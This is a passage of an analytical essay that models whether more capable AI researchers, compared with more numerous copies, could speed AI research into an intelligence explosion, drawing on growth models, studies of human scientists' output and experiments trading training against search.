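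Researcher quality has no comparable definition. Nobody knows how many days an ordinary researcher needs to match one day of a researcher who is twice as capable, and for some discoveries no number of days would be enough. A quality gain may also affect more than the labour half of the equation. A researcher who can tell in advance which one of ten experiments will work saves the computation for the other nine, and neither extra copies nor faster thinking does that by itself.

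The number of copies may also grow far beyond the historical record. Chan and colleagues estimate that if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as current ones, one leading developer's computation could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers. The leading companies employ thousands. Trammell doubts that λ stays constant over such a range. No number of today's engineers can double a robot factory's productivity within ten minutes, because they have to design, build and test improvements in turn. A project can use only so many researchers at any time, and adding more does nothing until better tools for dividing and combining the work raise that limit.

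Such a limit would greatly affect the value of quality. With a constant λ, it doesn't matter whether the parallel penalty applies to capability, because a different γ makes up for it. Near the limit, a quality gain that works like extra copies is worth almost nothing, while one that works like extra speed keeps its value. Trammell lists more intelligent AI researchers and more numerous ones as separate ways to speed up research. If Trammell is right that a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter constraint, research teams have rarely been near the limit, so past headcounts can't show whether quality works like extra copies or extra speed.

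### The exchange rate an explosion would need

Suppose that AI systems supply all research effort and that experiments are not a constraint. The response of research effort to capability is then just γ, and the three-factor condition becomes:

r · γ · ε(C,A) > 1

The product γ·ε(C,A) is the number of doublings of parallel copies that would help research as much as one doubling of the effective compute used to train a better model. Chan and colleagues assume that effective labour rises in proportion to training efficiency, which sets the product to 1 and reduces the condition to the familiar r > 1.

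More generally, progress accelerates if one doubling of effective compute is worth more than 1/r doublings of copies. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, so that threshold is between about 0.5 and 0.8 doublings. If r were 0.3, as in the American economy, the threshold would be just over three. Each threshold would double if running AI researchers accounted for only half of research effort and experiments for the rest.

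Headcount estimates are therefore necessary, because without r nobody can say how high the exchange rate has to be. But the exchange rate must be estimated from evidence in which ability varied, such as differences among human researchers or experiments with stronger and weaker models.

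## Why a smarter researcher may be worth more or less than the formula says

The Jones law treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough first-year computer science students must together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli uses this example to argue that the law is implausible for AI research. The effective-labour formula N = K·C^γ has the same weakness. With a constant γ, a given gain in capability is always worth the same multiple of copies, whether the laboratory runs ten or ten million, and whatever problem they work on. Several simple models imply that the true multiple is sometimes much higher than a constant γ fitted to ordinary teams would give. Others imply that it is lower, because a clever researcher has to wait for the same experiments as everyone else.

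### Rare ability

Suppose a field advances only as far as its best researcher can take it, and ability follows a normal distribution. The table shows how many researchers the field needs before we can expect one at each level of ability.

| Standard deviations above average | People needed to expect one | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 740 | |
| 4 | 32,000 | 43 |
| 5 | 3.5 million | 110 |
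| 6 | 1 billion | 290 |

A training scheme that raised everyone's ability by one standard deviation would raise the best researcher's by the same amount. To improve its best researcher that much by hiring, a field of 740 people would have to grow 43-fold, and a field of 3.5 million 290-fold. A forecaster who measures the exchange rate between ability and headcount in a small team and applies it to a huge one will therefore underestimate how many researchers a gain in ability is worth.

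The exchange rate rises because each extra person adds less than the last. The training scheme has the same benefit in both fields, and only the number of extra people needed to match it changes. A calculation that uses the higher exchange rate for a huge team therefore also needs a lower λ for that team, because the effect of quality on progress depends on λ multiplied by γ. Combining the high exchange rate with an r estimated from small teams would overstate the returns to quality.

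Copies of one AI model don't differ in ability as people do, but their attempts at a problem differ, and the same arithmetic applies to the best attempt. Extra copies add even less when they share blind spots. Trammell notes that current instances of a model have highly correlated biases, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Suppose a solution requires an attempt two standard deviations above average. If the attempts are independent, it takes about 44 of them. If three quarters of the variance comes from something all the copies share, and that shared part is average, it takes about 32,000. Trammell expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, which would restore some of the value of extra copies.

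The steep rise in the table comes from the thin tail of the bell curve, but research output may not have a thin tail. Suppose instead that the share of researchers above a given level of output falls to a quarter each time that level doubles. A field of any size then needs four times as many people to double the output of its best member. Doubling everyone's output is then always worth four times as many people, so a constant γ is exactly right.

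Fields also differ in how much they depend on their best people. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes the public contest to train NanoGPT faster. Over 77 records, the training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.4, which is about five halvings. Muon, a new method for updating the model's weights, was one of the deepest ideas, but it contributed only about a third of one halving. Two records that mostly applied known techniques from elsewhere gave larger speedups. The contest understates Muon's importance, because developers have since used it to train models with up to a trillion parameters. Still, most of the progress in the contest came from the accumulation of other improvements, many of which researchers of ordinary ability can supply.

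### Long chains of steps

The economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model (1993) is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A product that takes many steps is worth little if any one of them fails, so the model multiplies the steps' success rates together. Small differences in reliability then become large differences in output.

If a research project has 100 steps that must all go right, a researcher who gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts. At 95%, the researcher succeeds about once in 169 attempts, and at 97.5%, about once in 13. The first halving of the error rate is therefore worth as much as making over 200 times as many attempts, and the second, about 13 times as many. For the next two halvings, the multiples are about 3.6 and 1.9. Quality is worth most on projects that are barely within a researcher's ability,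 and less as success becomes routine.

The same calculation applies to the length of task that an AI system can complete. Tadepalli cites an earlier model by Ord in which a system has a constant chance of failure for each unit of time the task would take a person. Halving that chance doubles the length of task that the system completes half the time. On a task ten times the original length, success rises from about one in 1,000 to one in 32. On a task of the original length, it rises only from 50% to 71%.

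Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result for firms in general in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. In their model, a firm can hand a run of consecutive steps to AI, and productivity rises non-linearly as the AI gets better. Their evidence supports the idea that AI takes over neighbouring steps together, but it doesn't measure how much a better model adds to research.

The O-ring advantage depends heavily on when mistakes are found. If the laboratory can check every step, a copy that fails has to redo only that step, and at 95% reliability the 100-step project takes about 105 attempts at single steps. If the laboratory can check only at the end, the project takes 169 complete runs. Checking after every ten steps reduces this to the equivalent of fewer than two complete runs. Long chains therefore favour quality mainly when errors are found late, as when a flawed test set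 spoils months of comparisons. Where a program can check each piece of work, many weaker copies can do nearly as well as fewer stronger ones.

### Ideas out of reach

More attempts don't help if no attempt can succeed. Cunningham and Shetty compare AI research to a tree from which a person can pick every apple and a robot only the lower ones. Write h for the share of ideas within an AI agent's reach. After a search effort of x, the agent working alone has found this share of all the ideas:

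h(1 − e^(−x))

Suppose the agent's reach, h, is 40%. When x is 1, the agent has found 25% of the ideas. Doubling the effort raises this to 35%, while a better agent with a reach of 50% would have found 32% with the original effort, so extra copies help more at this stage. When x is 4, the first agent has found 39%. Doubling its effort now adds less than one percentage point, while switching to the better agent adds ten. The exchange rate therefore depends on how thoroughly the laboratory has already searched, so a constant γ can't represent it.

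Cunningham and Shetty judged that the agents of March 2026 could improve well-studied algorithms by as much as a professional could in a week to a month. Running an agent twice didn't double the improvement. Two of the improvements that AI systems contributed to the NanoGPT contest each cut training time by about 1%. Under the model, each stronger generation of agents will reach a new layer of ideas and then stall, so these figures apply only to the March 2026 agents.

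By contrast, a system more capable than any human could find ideas that no human can. Even the easiest of these ideas would still be undiscovered when the first such system began its search, so an estimate of its returns based on the historical fishing-out exponent β would be too low.

This advantage would last only if the new layer contains enough ideas. Cunningham and Shetty assume that, once enough ideas have been found to build a useful agent, the agent's reach grows in proportion to the ideas it has found. Suppose a one-point gain in reach exposes two points' worth of ideas, and each point of ideas adds 0.6 points of reach. The next gain is then 1.2 points, and agents can keep improving without human help. If the layer contains only 1.5 points' worth of ideas, the next gain is 0.9 points and progress fades. Records of human research can't show how many ideas lie beyond human reach, so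 the argument is a reason to be more uncertain about superhuman systems, which might find very little there.

### Limits on parallel work

Trammell's paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, summarised in July 2026, builds the limit on useful researchers into the growth model. It replaces research input with either the total research effort or the amount that current tools can coordinate, whichever is smaller. One such tool is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project. If a laboratory runs a million copies of an AI researcher but its tools can coordinate only 50,000 at once, another million copies would not increase its research input.

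The speed of an explosion then depends on how fast the ceiling rises. In the notation of the Jones law, suppose each doubling of software raises the ceiling by θ doublings. If θ is below 1, the number of copies eventually outgrows the ceiling, and the condition for acceleration changes from r > 1 to θ·r > 1. With an r of 1.4, this gives simple versions of Trammell's three cases:

- If θ is 1 or more, the ceiling keeps up with the number of copies and the usual result holds.
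- If θ is 0.8, the product is 1.12, so progress still accelerates, but more slowly.
- If θ is about 0.7, the product is 1. Automation may raise the growth rate, but growth then stays exponential.

Historical growth rates can therefore provide stronger evidence against an explosion than for one. If software has improved more slowly than research inputs have grown, Trammell's model gives no explosion with fixed inputs. If software has improved faster, the outcome also depends on θ, which researchers have barely studied.

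Switching from human to AI researchers could raise the ceiling sharply. New copies can start with the same weights and context, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. But Trammell expects this to be a single large jump, after which better coordination becomes a research problem again. Coordination might keep getting harder because, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests, a growing population of AI researchers could take the most divisible tasks first, leaving each additional researcher with work that is harder to split.

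A better model might also let more agents work together usefully, by planning work that overlaps less. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT, for a fixed time and finding the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate work. Repeating the test with a stronger model would show whether that point changes with model quality.

### Experiments, data and waiting time

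Even the best idea needs a test. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, to scientific progress. If a fraction f of the work becomes S times faster, the work as a whole becomes this many times faster:

1 / (1 − f + f/S)

Suppose an AI laboratory spends four days planning an experiment and six days running it. Making the planning 90 times faster would speed up the whole cycle by only about 65%, and making it instantaneous would speed it up by 67%. More, faster or smarter planners can't reduce the cycle below the six days the experiment takes to run. A forecast that treats better planning as equivalent to more of the whole research process will therefore overstate its effect.

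Cunningham and colleagues list other inputs that could limit how much a better model adds to research. Research may still need human labour if AI systems can do only some parts of it, and it needs computation to run the models. A shortage of good training data could also hold back the next generation of models. The harder any of these inputs is to replace, the less a gain in capability adds. Data may be the least serious constraint. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress makes better use of data, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that AI researchers could go back over existing data.

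Waiting time can matter even when inputs are plentiful, because a more capable model usually requires a new training run. Ord calls the time for one cycle of the feedback loop the generation time. Suppose a model with ability A always builds a successor with ability A + A². Starting from 1, ability rises to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, which takes two years if each generation takes six months. In the corresponding continuous equation, where improvements take effect at once, ability reaches infinity after six months. A fixed generation time prevents ability from becoming infinite by any given date, but growth in this example is still extremely fast. The need to wait is therefore a good objection to the most extreme forecasts, but only a weak objection to high returns to quality.

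The time needed to train a new model limits gains in quality more than gains in quantity, because some efficiency gains, such as lower numerical precision, let a laboratory run more copies of a model it already has. But some improvements in quality are quick too. Ord's examples include fine-tuning a model and changing the software around it.

### Choosing better experiments

A better researcher can also ease a shortage of computation by learning more from each experiment. *You can't skip exploration* divides research output into three factors: how many experiments are run, how much general insight the researcher draws from each result, and how informative the chosen experiments are. Extra copies of a researcher mainly increase the number of experiments, and only while there is spare computation, while a better researcher can increase the other two factors.

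Suppose a laboratory has 100 proposals whose benefits follow a bell curve, and it can test only one. If a researcher picks the most promising proposal, its expected benefit exceeds that of a random choice by 2.5 standard deviations times the correlation between the researcher's forecasts and the true benefits. The gain is half a standard deviation if the correlation is 0.2 and a full standard deviation if it is 0.4. A laboratory choosing at random would have to test four proposals to match the larger gain. A perfect forecaster gains 2.5 standard deviations, which the laboratory could otherwise achieve only by testing all 100.

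This effect would matter most if the more pessimistic of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates is right and labour can't replace experiments at all. Extra copies would then be useless once all the chips were in use, but better foresight would still speed up progress.

Intelligence can save only so many experiments. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 equally likely designs works, and each experiment gives a yes-or-no answer. Testing the designs one at a time takes about 500 experiments on average. A researcher who can devise tests that each rule out half the remaining designs needs only ten. Even a smarter researcher couldn't reliably succeed with fewer, because nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 512 possibilities. Doing better would require experiments with more than two possible results, or prior reasons to favour some designs.

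Those prior reasons mostly come from earlier experiments. *You can't skip exploration* argues that research taste, the learned sense of which experiments will be informative, is specific to a field and goes out of date as the field changes. AI systems could acquire some of it from laboratory records and interviews with experts, and could pool their experience better than people can, but they would still need new results as their discoveries led them into unfamiliar areas. Small experiments also can't fully replace large ones when an algorithm's benefit appears only at scale. A very able researcher may therefore need far fewer large runs and then run short of computation again.

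### Problems that yield to trial and error

Knowing in advance which ideas will work adds little when testing them takes little compute. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to the training of a small language model over two days. According to Cunningham and Shetty, about 20 of the changes helped, and together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. Each trial took around five minutes on one chip, so knowing in advance which 20 would work would have saved about 57 hours of one chip's time. The same foresight would be worth far more for training runs that occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Cunningham and Shetty therefore think that agents will find the main training run of a large model harder to improve than parts of AI development where they can test ideas with little compute.

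Foresight is also worth less when chance limits how well anyone can predict the outcome. In the example with 100 proposals, even the best possible forecaster's correlation might be no higher than 0.4, and no gain in intelligence could then save more than the equivalent of three of the four tests. The model that Nelson (1959) built for the United States Air Force in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* supports running several projects side by side in the early, cheaper stages of development, most clearly when the Air Force seeks a large technical advance. Early in ambitious research, several competent attempts may therefore do more than one brilliant researcher's best guess.

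### Gains on narrow tasks

AI systems may also improve mainly on tasks that a program can score. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, such as scoring well on AI research benchmarks, from broad ones that matter across the economy. If narrow gains account for most of the rise in a capability index, an extra point on that index may add less to research than it did in the past.

Tadepalli's model puts a ceiling on such gains. It counts doing an already automated task better as efficiency, since a better result is treated like a cheaper one. Suppose AI systems can do a share α of research tasks and people have to do the rest. However good or cheap the AI becomes at its own share, total research output can't exceed what the people would produce alone multiplied by:

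(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Here σ measures how easily the laboratory can substitute one research task for another. If it can't substitute them at all, σ is 0 and Amdahl's law gives the ceiling, which is a factor of two when AI can do half the tasks. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the ceiling is about six when AI can do half the tasks and about 370 when it can do 90%. A narrow gain can therefore be worth a lot once AI can do most research tasks, but little before then.

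Narrow gains may also be enough to accelerate AI research. A program can measure how well a new training method works, and the feedback loop needs only the ability to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI research could therefore accelerate without a matching acceleration elsewhere. They also note that AI could become very good at some kinds of optimisation but not others, and that the others could then slow the whole process.

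### Is an efficiency-only model a lower bound?

Ord's view that an efficiency-only model gives something of a lower bound assumes that an extra option can't hurt. Bottlenecks that limit what clever researchers can do don't refute this by themselves, because a laboratory that gains nothing from cleverness can still run more copies.

Under DeepMind's scaling rule, a laboratory that discovers how to halve a model's size can either double the number of copies it runs or build a better model with two doublings of effective compute. The better model is the right choice if each doubling of effective compute is worth more than half a doubling of copies. If it is worth less, the laboratory can run more copies instead and loses nothing.

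This argument supports a numerical lower bound only if the estimated return to copies is right, and that estimate is very uncertain. Tadepalli estimates a return of 1.07 by dividing the yearly growth in the efficiency of running AI models on fixed tasks (0.92 log units) by the yearly growth in research labour (0.86). In simulations that vary the inputs over plausible ranges, the return exceeds 1 in 56% of cases. Efficiency growth is the largest source of uncertainty, and published estimates of it differ by as much as a factor of ten. If the true return is 0.8, a loop that relies on copies fades. The lower bound is then a temporary speedup, and whether an explosion follows depends entirely on quality.

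Efficiency-only models also tend to assume that AI can already do all of the research. If people still have to do some of it, more efficient copies eventually reach Tadepalli's ceiling, which rises only if AI becomes able to do more of the tasks. In that model, expanding what AI can do isn't enough on its own to sustain a feedback loop either, because a fixed stock of computation then has to cover more tasks. But this doesn't rule out a feedback loop driven by better research from the same number of copies, because those gains count as efficiency in the model.

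Limits on parallel work can make the supposed lower bound too high even when the measured return is correct. Suppose the historical value of r is 1.4, but each doubling of software raises the ceiling on useful copies by only 0.6 doublings. The product is 0.84, which is below 1, so once the number of copies reaches the ceiling, progress from copies alone slows, although the efficiency-only forecast shows acceleration. Gains in quality would have to make up that shortfall before they could produce an explosion.

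## Differences among human researchers

Human researchers differ widely in ability, so comparing their careers can show what ability adds when the number of people stays the same. Their output is unequal. In 1926 Alfred Lotka counted the publications of chemists and physicists and found that the number of authors with n papers was roughly 1/n² of the number with one. If a field of 1,000 authors follows this rule, about 600 publish one paper, 150 publish two and 6 publish ten.

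William Shockley, one of the inventors of the transistor, found similar inequality inside research laboratories and proposed an explanation in 1957. He treated a scientist's output of papers as the product of eight abilities, including thinking of a good problem, making headway on it, recognising a worthwhile result and deciding when to stop. Someone who is 50% better at all eight then produces 1.5^8, or about 26 times as much, while someone 50% better at only one produces 50% more. If AI research works this way, a model that improves a little at every part of the job is worth far more than one that improves a lot at a single part.

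However, unequal output doesn't prove unequal ability. An early success can bring a scientist money, students and a better post, which lead to more papers. A skewed distribution also doesn't make the best people especially hard to replace by hiring, because under Lotka's rule, a field with twice as many authors can expect its most prolific member to publish about twice as much.

### Mathematical talent in teenagers

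*Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) measures ability by scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, so the measure predates any research career. It follows the 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000. Contestants solve six problems for up to 42 points. The average score was 16, with a standard deviation of 11.

Among contestants from the same country and year, each extra point was associated with 2.6% more mathematics papers and 4.3% more citations later in life. One standard deviation in the score corresponds to about a third more papers and 60% more citations. Part of this difference arises because higher scorers were more likely to become mathematicians. Only 22% of contestants earned a doctorate in mathematics, and each extra point raised the chance by one percentage point. The figures therefore don't isolate how much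 more an able researcher produces than a less able one.

The advantage is much larger for exceptional achievements. An Olympiad gold medallist was 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from a top-ten department. That ratio is based on very few people, since only 0.2% of the contestants, nine or ten in all, won a Fields Medal. But Olympiad medallists also had a much larger lead in invitations to speak at the International Congress of Mathematicians than in papers published.

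High scorers with fewer opportunities produced less research. Contestants from low-income countries published 34% fewer papers and received 56% fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same score. Each additional point was associated with 2.6% more papers, so the gap in papers is equivalent to about 13 points, slightly more than one standard deviation.

The scores are also an imperfect measure of research ability. Olympiad problems have known solutions and take hours, while a researcher may spend years on a question that turns out to have no answer. Chance also affects the scores, which makes the link between ability and output look weaker than it is. Still, the scores help predict later research, and *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang) reports that science Olympiads in general are a strong early signal of scientific talent.

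### Ability and luck

Luck also affects which papers succeed. In 2016 Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, tried to separate it from ability, using the publication records of 2,887 physicists. They found that a physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. They therefore wrote the number of citations that a paper receives in its first ten years as:

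c = Q · p

Every physicist draws a project's potential, p, at random from the same distribution. Q is specific to each physicist and stays roughly constant throughout a career.

On a logarithmic scale, the variance of p is 0.93 and that of Q is 0.21, so Q explains only about 18% of the variation between single papers. Over 20 papers, much of the luck averages out, and Q explains about 80% of the variation between physicists' averages. A physicist one standard deviation above the mean in Q receives about 2.5 times as many citations per paper as one a standard deviation below.

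In the model, a less able physicist can compensate only a little by writing more. A physicist with a Q of 1.2 has to write at least 100 papers before the best of them can be expected to reach 30 citations, whereas the best of 100 papers by a physicist with a Q of 10 can be expected to reach 250. Doubling the number of papers adds only 7 citations to the first physicist's best paper, but more than 50 to the second's.

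How much ability is worth relative to numbers depends on what counts as output. If total citations matter, doubling Q has the same effect as doubling the number of papers. If only the best paper matters, the distribution that Sinatra and colleagues fitted implies that a physicist with about 100 papers would need about nine times as many to double the citations of the best one. With Q as the measure of capability, γ would be 1 in the first case and about 3 in the second. The NanoGPT contest looks more like the first case, because most of its progress came from many small improvements, while a field that depends on one breakthrough looks more like the second.

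Q may reflect more than ability. Sinatra described it, in Northeastern University's *New study*, as "a measure of how the scientific community perceives an individual's output". She said it could also depend on where a scientist studied and worked, and even on gender. The sample includes only physicists who had published for at least 20 years with no long gaps, about one in 80 of those in the original records. It excludes people who left physics early, so the differences among everyone who trained as a physicist are probably larger. But AI companies also select their researchers heavily, so the narrower range may be the better guide to differences among their staff.

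### Losing the best scientists

Comparing careers can't fully separate a scientist's ability from the advantages that came with success. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, instead looked at what happened to coauthors' work when a leading scientist died. They identified 112 leading life scientists who died suddenly while still active, and matched their coauthors with similar scientists whose own leading collaborators had lived.

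After a star researcher died, the coauthors' output fell by 5 to 8% and didn't recover. This measure of output gives more weight to papers in widely cited journals. Each star had 47 coauthors on average, so the coauthors' combined loss was about the normal output of two to four of them. The papers that the star would have written alone were lost as well.

The coauthors seem to have lost a source of ideas more than a source of money or influence. Output fell by 12.2% among those whose topics were closest to the star's, while coauthors at the star's institution lost no more than the rest. The loss was also greater when the star's work was heavily cited, but not when the star was especially well funded. Azoulay and colleagues infer that the death of an ordinary scientist would have had a smaller effect. They didn't test this directly, so it is hard to say how much of the loss was due to the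 star's quality and how much to losing any regular collaborator.

A subfield can recover from the death of a star scientist even when the star's collaborators publish less in it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined the subfields in which 452 star scientists had worked before they died. After the deaths, papers by the stars' collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to similar subfields whose stars lived, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The total number of papers, excluding the stars' own, rose by about 5%, although this estimate is imprecise. The new papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited, and many came from outsiders to the subfield.

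This makes it hard to argue that a field depends on its stars as much as their citation counts suggest. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leading figure. If so, the star's presence discouraged work that others would have done. But the outsiders presumably would have worked on something else, so other fields may have lost what this one gained. The deterrent effect also comes from human scientists' careers and reputations, so an AI laboratory that replaces its model with a better one may not face it.

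*Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares how losing scientists and losing buildings affected the output of German university departments. The Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists, and Allied bombing later destroyed buildings at some of the same universities. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction persisted in the long run. An equal percentage loss of physical capital reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered.

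Most of this comparison concerns the number of scientists, but it also bears on their quality, because losing star scientists did much more damage than losing others. The loss to science may have been smaller than the loss to the departments, since many of the dismissed scientists continued their work abroad. The small effect of the bombing is also a poor guide to how much an AI laboratory depends on its chips, because training a large model requires hardware, while a physicist could write papers in a borrowed office.

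### The same people in larger teams

Researchers who move between small and large teams provide evidence about numbers while ability stays roughly the same. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. Their measure of disruption asks whether later work treats a paper as a new starting point or as a continuation of earlier research:

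D = (n_i − n_j) / (n_i + n_j + n_k)

Here n_i is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, n_j is the number that cite both, and n_k is the number that cite only the references. A paper scores 1 if it completely displaces its predecessors and −1 if later papers always cite it alongside them.

About 8.6% of single-author papers were among the most disruptive 5%, compared with 1.4% of ten-author papers. But ten-author papers were 50% more likely than average to be among the most cited 5%. Larger teams were still less disruptive when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same author, so the difference isn't simply due to more original people preferring small teams.

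This pattern gives some support to the idea that the parallel penalty is larger for finding new directions than for developing existing ones. If extra researchers mostly extend what is already known, a laboratory can't rely on them to replace someone who would have changed direction. But researchers choose a team to suit the project, and a large experiment may need 50 people whatever their ability. The pattern also didn't hold consistently in engineering and computer science, the fields closest to AI. The computer science data may be unrepresentative, since they cover journals but not the conferences where computer scientists publish most of their work.

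Team size may also be a proxy for how people collaborate. *Small teams disrupt?* (2026) describes a preprint in which Bili Zheng and Jianhua Hou argue that the way people collaborate matters more than the number of people. If they are right, a laboratory could avoid some of the penalty for large teams by dividing its AI researchers into small independent groups.

### Champions against crowds

In a 1999 chess game, one very strong player faced a large number of weaker ones. Garry Kasparov, then the highest-rated player in the world, played over the internet against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. The crowd had a day to vote on each of its moves. Four teenage experts recommended moves, and members of the crowd analysed the position together on a public message board. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

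Almost any member of the crowd would have lost quickly alone, so working together clearly made them much stronger. But much of the gain came from finding and following the best members. For example, Irina Krush, a 15-year-old expert who became the crowd's main analyst, proposed an early move that took the game into unfamiliar territory. A crowd of 50,000 copies of the average member might therefore have done much worse.

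One win is weak evidence of how much stronger Kasparov was than the crowd. Suppose White, the side he played, wins 30% of games between equals at this level. If he was 200 points stronger on the usual chess rating scale, he might have won about 55%, so his victory would be less than twice as likely as if the crowd was his equal. In later games of this kind, Viswanathan Anand beat nearly 70,000 people in 2024, but more than 143,000 people held Magnus Carlsen to a draw in 2025.

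Even a long series of such games would be better evidence about problems with quick feedback than about research in general. Once a strong player points out a good move, others can examine the replies within hours, but a research team may need months and a lot of computation to find out which of its members had the right idea.

### Converting output into headcount

Suppose an able researcher produces 2.5 times as much as an ordinary one, as in the physics data. If researchers working in parallel never hinder one another, 100 able researchers produce as much as 250 ordinary ones.

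With a parallel penalty, the answer depends on how the advantage works in a team. If λ is 0.6 and replacing everyone with an able researcher makes the whole team 2.5 times as productive, then matching it with ordinary researchers requires a larger team by a factor of:

2.5^(1/0.6) ≈ 4.6

The 100 able researchers are then worth about 460 ordinary ones. But if they duplicate one another's work as much as a larger team of ordinary researchers would, they are worth only 250, and progress speeds up by a factor of 2.5^0.6, or about 1.7. Studies of individual careers can't show which case is right, because they compare people while the rest of the field stays the same.

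The ratio of 2.5 is also a questionable starting point because it is based on citations, and a paper with twice as many citations needn't advance its field twice as far. Some papers are cited more because their authors are famous, while others introduce useful methods that become so standard that nobody cites the paper.

Successful scientists also have more resources. The 112 stars in *Superstar Extinction* had each received about $11 million in grants from the US National Institutes of Health. If one scientist runs a laboratory of ten people and another runs a laboratory of four, the first could produce 2.5 times as much without being more able. The ratio would then measure the difference in the number of people, which it is supposed to hold constant.

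Someone else might also have made the same discovery soon afterwards. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus. If a scientist makes a discovery two years before anyone else would have, that scientist's citation count reflects the whole discovery, but the field has gained only two years. Those years may still matter a great deal when forecasting how fast AI will improve.

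Most of these problems overstate the value of ability, but some understate it. A citation count for one scientist leaves out the ideas that helped 47 coauthors, and noise in a test score makes the effect of talent look smaller than it is. If resources, reputation and replaceable discoveries account for half of the gap on a logarithmic scale, the ratio falls from 2.5 to about 1.6. Each able researcher is then worth 1.6 ordinary ones without the parallel penalty, or about 2.1 if the whole advantage carries over to a team with a λ of 0.6.

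Converting either figure into an exchange rate for AI would also require knowing how many doublings of effective compute it takes to get from a model that works like the ordinary researcher to one that works like the able one, and human careers provide no information about that.

### Beyond the best humans

Studies of scientists include no one more able than the best human scientists, so a forecast for much more able AI systems has to extend the trend past them. Tom Davidson does this by counting standard deviations. Beyond the human range, the trend could become steeper if more able researchers can find new kinds of ideas, or flatter if the best people already achieve nearly as much as the available experiments allow.

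*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, draws evidence from the wider gap between humans and other primates. A human brain is between three and four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and the two lineages separated only several million years ago. Later improvements along the human line didn't take evolution vastly longer to produce than earlier ones. Yet humans build cities and spacecraft, which no group of chimpanzees does, however large. Yudkowsky concluded that moderate improvements in brains had brought very large gains in practical ability, with no sign of steeply diminishing returns up to the human level.

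The main reply is that humans built spacecraft using tools, language and methods that billions of people had developed over thousands of generations, not with their individual brains alone. Anatomically modern humans have existed for about 300,000 years, but farming is about 12,000 years old and nearly all technology is more recent. Brains didn't grow over that period. Much of the visible gap between humans and chimpanzees therefore comes from the number of people, time and shared knowledge.

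Experiments with young children support this reply. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on physical problems, such as judging quantities and tracking hidden objects, but far better on social tasks, such as learning a solution by watching someone else. A child's main advantage at that age seems to be the ability to learn from other people, which also allows a culture to accumulate knowledge.

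Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, added another objection in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Evolution didn't select chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so they may be much worse at it than their brain size would allow. Human ancestors could have improved quickly once selection began to favour such skills. AI developers already train their systems for useful work, so they may have fewer easy gains of this kind left.

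Culture doesn't explain the whole gap between humans and chimpanzees, because chimpanzees also live in groups and have had just as much time to accumulate knowledge. They pass on some tool use but accumulate very little. Some difference in individual ability was needed before a larger population could achieve much more, which fits the idea that extra copies are useless when a problem is entirely beyond their ability. Another improvement of the same size might not bring as large a gain, because human ancestors gained the ability to build on what others had learned, while AI systems already acquire much of humanity's written knowledge in training.

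## Experiments that trade a better model against more attempts

Researchers can give the same task to a weaker AI model and a better-trained one, then let the weaker model make more attempts, or think for longer, until it does equally well. Human careers don't allow this comparison. The extra computation the weaker model needs shows how much quantity the better training is worth. If it needs four times as much computation on the task to match a model trained with twice the compute, one doubling of training compute is worth two doublings of quantity.

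### Training against search in a board game

Andy Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, made this comparison for Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens and each tries to connect two sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 models with AlphaZero, a method that trains a neural network by having it play against itself. AlphaZero also searches through possible continuations before each move, so Jones could take a trained model and change only how much it searched.

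On a nine-by-nine board, a model trained with ten times as much compute played equally well with about a fifteenth of the search compute during the game. Each doubling of training compute therefore replaced about 1.2 doublings of search compute. More training could not reduce the search below a single position, the minimum.

Jones also found that a player with twice the compute of its opponent won about two thirds of the time. The win rate is the same in a game where each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. If Hex works like that, better training has the same effect as more draws, so a better model and more attempts are interchangeable. Jones says the matching win rates may be a coincidence.

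### The 2023 estimates

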